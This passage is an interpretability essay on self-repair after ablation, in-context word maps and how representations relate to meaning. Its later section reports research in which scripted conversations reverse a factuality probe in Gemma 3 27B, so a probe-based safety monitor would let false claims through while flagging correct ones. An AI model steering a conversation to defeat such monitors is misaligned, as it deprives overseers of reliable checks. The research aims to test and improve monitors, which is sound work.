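Some of the repair occurred because the late MLPs, which normally lowered the score of the model's preferred token, lowered it less once the layer supporting that token was removed. Suppose one component adds 1 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. By the formula, self-repair is 0.7, although no other component has replaced the missing one.

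Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on ordinary text in several families of models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head sometimes even raised the correct token's score. They estimate that normalisation alone offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. In this step, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before calculating the scores. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the division magnifies everything left in it, without any representation having to change.

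### Taking over, or carrying on as before

McGrath and colleagues use a simple model to separate two of these cases. Let $u$ be the signal that the text calls for and $x$ the output of a first component, which normally equals $u$. A second component adds $f(x,u)$, so the network's output is

$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

Suppose the first component outputs $x$, which is $u$ when it is working and 0 when it is removed. The second component reads $x$ and outputs $f$, and the total is $y = x + f$. If the second component erases the first, $f = -x$. If it is a backup, $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. With $u = 2$, the eraser gives $y = 0$ whether or not the first component is working, and the backup gives $y = 2$ in both cases. Each second component follows the same function before and after the removal, because its weights have not changed, so in one sense it was always built to respond this way.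 Experiments can show whether it stays inactive until something is missing or responds to the signal all the time.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it responds all the time. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength, $\lambda$. At 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

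$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

For 68 of the 81 directions, the slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero, and for 52 of those it was negative. Suppose a direction with a negative slope has $\text{own}_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -0.6$. It normally contributes 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which counts against the verdict. With the signal at zero it contributes 0.2, which supports the verdict. Both values lie on the same line, but someone who had only deleted the signal would see the change of sign and think that the direction's role had changed. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. The weights alone partly predicted the size of the slope.

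Ahmad and colleagues' claim that self-repair has one explanation goes further than their evidence. They chose directions whose output weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity, and the linear relationship held only for signal strengths that occur naturally. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads, one at a time, from a small Pythia model. Heads that had been suppressing the answer gradually stopped doing so, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict, but backup heads also contributed more. The backup heads barely responded when the researchers blocked only the direct path to them from the retrieval heads, so they must have been reacting to some other consequence of the removal.

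Some components counteract others during normal use. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. The pattern appeared only later in training, which suggests that the models learned it. But GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern, so the pattern can't fully explain self-repair.

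The backup heads in GPT-2 are the best candidates for real substitutes. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", certain heads copy "Mary" to the output, and when researchers remove them, backup heads copy it instead. Rushing and Nanda point out that backup heads can also copy names on other texts with nothing removed. The backup heads also start copying names when given the residual stream that the main heads normally read. They seem to do the same job as the main heads but on different occasions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for substitutes by removing the main heads first and then measuring how much more the remaining heads matter. In 11 of 12 tests, covering four kinds of mechanism, the heads that became more important tended to be the ones compensating for the removal.

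### What the substitute represents

Suppose a backup head writes a "Mary" direction whenever that name is needed and no earlier head has supplied it. After the main heads are removed, it writes this direction on many sentences where it used to write nothing. A localist who defines the direction's meaning by the texts that activate it has to say that the meaning has widened. Someone who thinks meaning depends on the components that read a direction can say that it is unchanged, because the direction still makes the output layer more likely to produce "Mary", and "Mary" is still correct in the same circumstances.

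This reverses the usual pattern, in which the localist concludes that meanings stay the same. A role theorist can also conclude that the meaning stays the same if a head's role includes how it would respond to every possible input, since that role already covered the case where the main heads supply nothing. If the role includes only the connections in use, it has changed. A strict holist who defines roles this way would add that the meanings of all connected representations have changed too.

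The localist could avoid this result by saying that a representation can track states of the network as well as texts. The direction would then stand for "Mary is needed and missing" both before and after the removal. Similarly, McGrath and colleagues suggest that the MLPs that lower the preferred token's score may have no clear meaning in terms of the input, because they respond to the model's own computations. But on the localist's revised account, the content of the "Mary" direction would depend on what the other heads are supposed to supply, which is closer to molecularism.

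By contrast, theories that base content on training imply that removing a head does not change what the backup head's output represents, because no one removed heads during training. It is less clear whether substituting for other heads is part of the backup head's function. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would make substitutes useful. If so, training would have favoured backup heads partly because they can replace others. Otherwise, their response to removal is a side effect, as the repair from normalisation seems to be.

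### Familiar words on an unfamiliar map

A prompt can give a word a new use without changing the network. In *ICLR* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues arranged common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. They then took a long random walk between neighbouring words and gave Llama 3.1 8B the list of words visited, but not the grid itself. For each word, they averaged the model's activations over that word's appearances among the last 50 tokens, then plotted the averages along the two directions in which the averages varied most.

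With enough of the walk in the prompt, the plotted points formed the grid. When the words were on a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as one would expect of two fruits, but almost opposite each other by layer 26, as they were on the ring. Park and colleagues measured the match by adding up the squared distances between neighbours:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

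Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. This quantity fell as the walk got longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting which words could come next.

Park and colleagues connect these results with Harman's and Block's theories of conceptual role, since a word's representation changed when the word began to play a new part. A localist would expect some change too, because "apple" now stands for something new, a place on a map. The change may also have a simpler cause, because a word's vector contains information about the word just before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaging a word's vectors over many appearances would mix in information about its neighbours and bring neighbouring words closer together, even if the model had not inferred the grid. However,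 Park and colleagues found that changing the activations along the plotted directions affected the model's ability to choose valid next words, so the model seems to make some use of the map.

The old meaning may also survive alongside the new one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a different order, the model's usual circle of days was still present in the two directions of greatest variation, and the new ring appeared in the next two. For unrelated words, the plots showed only the grid because it accounted for more of the variation among those words than anything else did. The model could still encode the fact that an apple is a fruit in directions the plots left out.

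*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model can do anything else with its new map. The paper reproduced the effect in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The models continued a walk well when it was in their own unfinished reply, but badly when it was in the user's message and they had to start a reply, even though the maps were about equally good in both cases. In another test, the prompt showed the walk and then examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it. The models reached about 40% accuracy at best on a four-by-four grid, but some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates.

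Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a context if one can read it from the activations but it has no causal effect on the response. On Churchland's view, the arrangement of the points is enough to give "apple" a new content. On a conceptual role theory, a mostly inert map adds very little to the meaning of "apple", because it supports hardly any new inferences.

### A probe that reads backwards

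If context can rearrange the representations of words, it might also affect a direction that a safety monitor relies on. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied a direction for factuality in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, gave the model each question with both possible answers, and trained a probe on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If $\phi$ is the probe's reading, the margin over a set of questions is

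$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

where $a_i^+$ is the correct answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the incorrect one. A negative margin means that the probe tends to rate incorrect answers as more factual.

Lampinen and colleagues found that their first probe for correct answers failed as soon as a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model began giving reversed answers. The probe might have learned only which answer the model was expected to give. They therefore trained a second probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to pick out correct answers whether or not the model was supposed to give them.

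They then placed two scripted conversations before the questions. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The table shows how often the model's own answers were correct.

| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| general facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
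| consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The second probe's margin also stayed positive for general facts and became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. A conversation about consciousness that Gemma itself took part in had a similar effect to the script. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model becoming conscious. The change was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion one.

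This makes it risky to fit a probe in one context and use it in another. A monitor that stopped conversations when the factuality reading was low would have let the false claims about chakras through and stopped the conversation at the correct ones. Testing the probe mid-conversation on general science questions would not have revealed the problem, because it still worked on those. When a probe fails after further training, the changed weights give a developer a reason to test it again, but here only the text had changed. However, Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, most of them chosen because they were likely to change the model's answers, so their results do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

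### A changed estimate or a changed meaning

A localist can reply that the direction still stands for factuality and that the model has changed its estimate of the facts, just as a thermometer's reading changes when the room gets warmer but still stands for temperature. The readings for the general questions support this reply, because they would have reversed too if the direction had come to stand for falsehood. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) likewise argues that a prompt can genuinely change what a model believes, so researchers should not assume that a belief found in one context persists in another.

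One of Lampinen and colleagues' experiments is hard to reconcile with this reply. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for, whereas an estimate of the facts should stay the same. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role. If so, the direction may always have stood for what the current speaker accepts, in which case it kept its meaning but was mislabelled from the start. This interpretation would explain why general facts were unaffected, since both sides accept them, and why stories had little effect, since a narrator does not have to accept what happens in the story. It also fits the opposite-day training, because someone playing that game does not accept the answers they give.

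A new probe could help to decide between these interpretations, but not if it is trained only on the disputed questions. The old probe's scores on those questions are reversed, so the same probe with its sign flipped would pass. The new probe would need to give high scores both to general truths and to the correct answers about chakras, in conversations it was not trained on. If a direction that does this exists, the model still has its original estimate, and the old direction either stopped tracking truth on this topic or never tracked it. If no such direction exists, the estimate has probably changed.

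There is some evidence that such directions exist. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested probes on models playing 15 characters who deny established facts. Earlier probes often failed, but a new one the researchers trained could still separate truth from falsehood. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play figures such as Darwin, who would have believed that light travels through an ether. With only a prompt, the model always identified itself as the character, although its answers to open-ended questions scored just 59 out of 100 on average for being in character. The prompt changed a truth probe's readings only slightly, but for all 15 characters the change favoured false claims the character would have believed over false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

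Sturgeon and colleagues' probe mostly tracked the facts, while Lampinen and colleagues' probe followed the speaker. This may be because the conversations were more persuasive than a description of Darwin, or because the two probes found different directions. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a recent hypothesis that models have many truth directions, some general and some specific to a subject. Running both probes on the same conversations would show which explanation is right.

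Behaviour provides another test. If the model has really changed its estimate, it should rely on the new claim in tasks that don't involve the character. When Lampinen and colleagues ended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the readings moved much of the way back towards the correct answers. The model may have stepped out of a role, but it may also have reconsidered the facts, because the user had just said that it was being evaluated and asked it to report anything problematic.

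The best evidence for a change of meaning comes from steering. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, just before the answer, that made the model more likely to say "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. Steering along it still made "Yes" more likely after the conversation about consciousness, but made "No" more likely after the one about chakras. A changed estimate does not easily explain the reversal, because the researchers set the activation themselves. A network with fixed weights can behave this way if a component that reads the direction in effect multiplies it by something that depends on the context, such as 1 in one conversation and −1 in another. If meaning covers that component's responses in every context, the direction can be said to have one complicated meaning throughout. On Bilgrami's contextual view, it means different things in the two conversations.

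This was a different direction from the factuality direction, which Lampinen and colleagues read only after the model had answered. To test the factuality direction, a researcher could let the model answer "Yes", raise the factuality reading at that word, and see whether the model then defends or retracts its answer. If raising the reading made the model defend its answer when there was no earlier conversation but retract it after the chakras conversation, the later layers would be using the direction in opposite ways, whatever the model's estimate of the facts.
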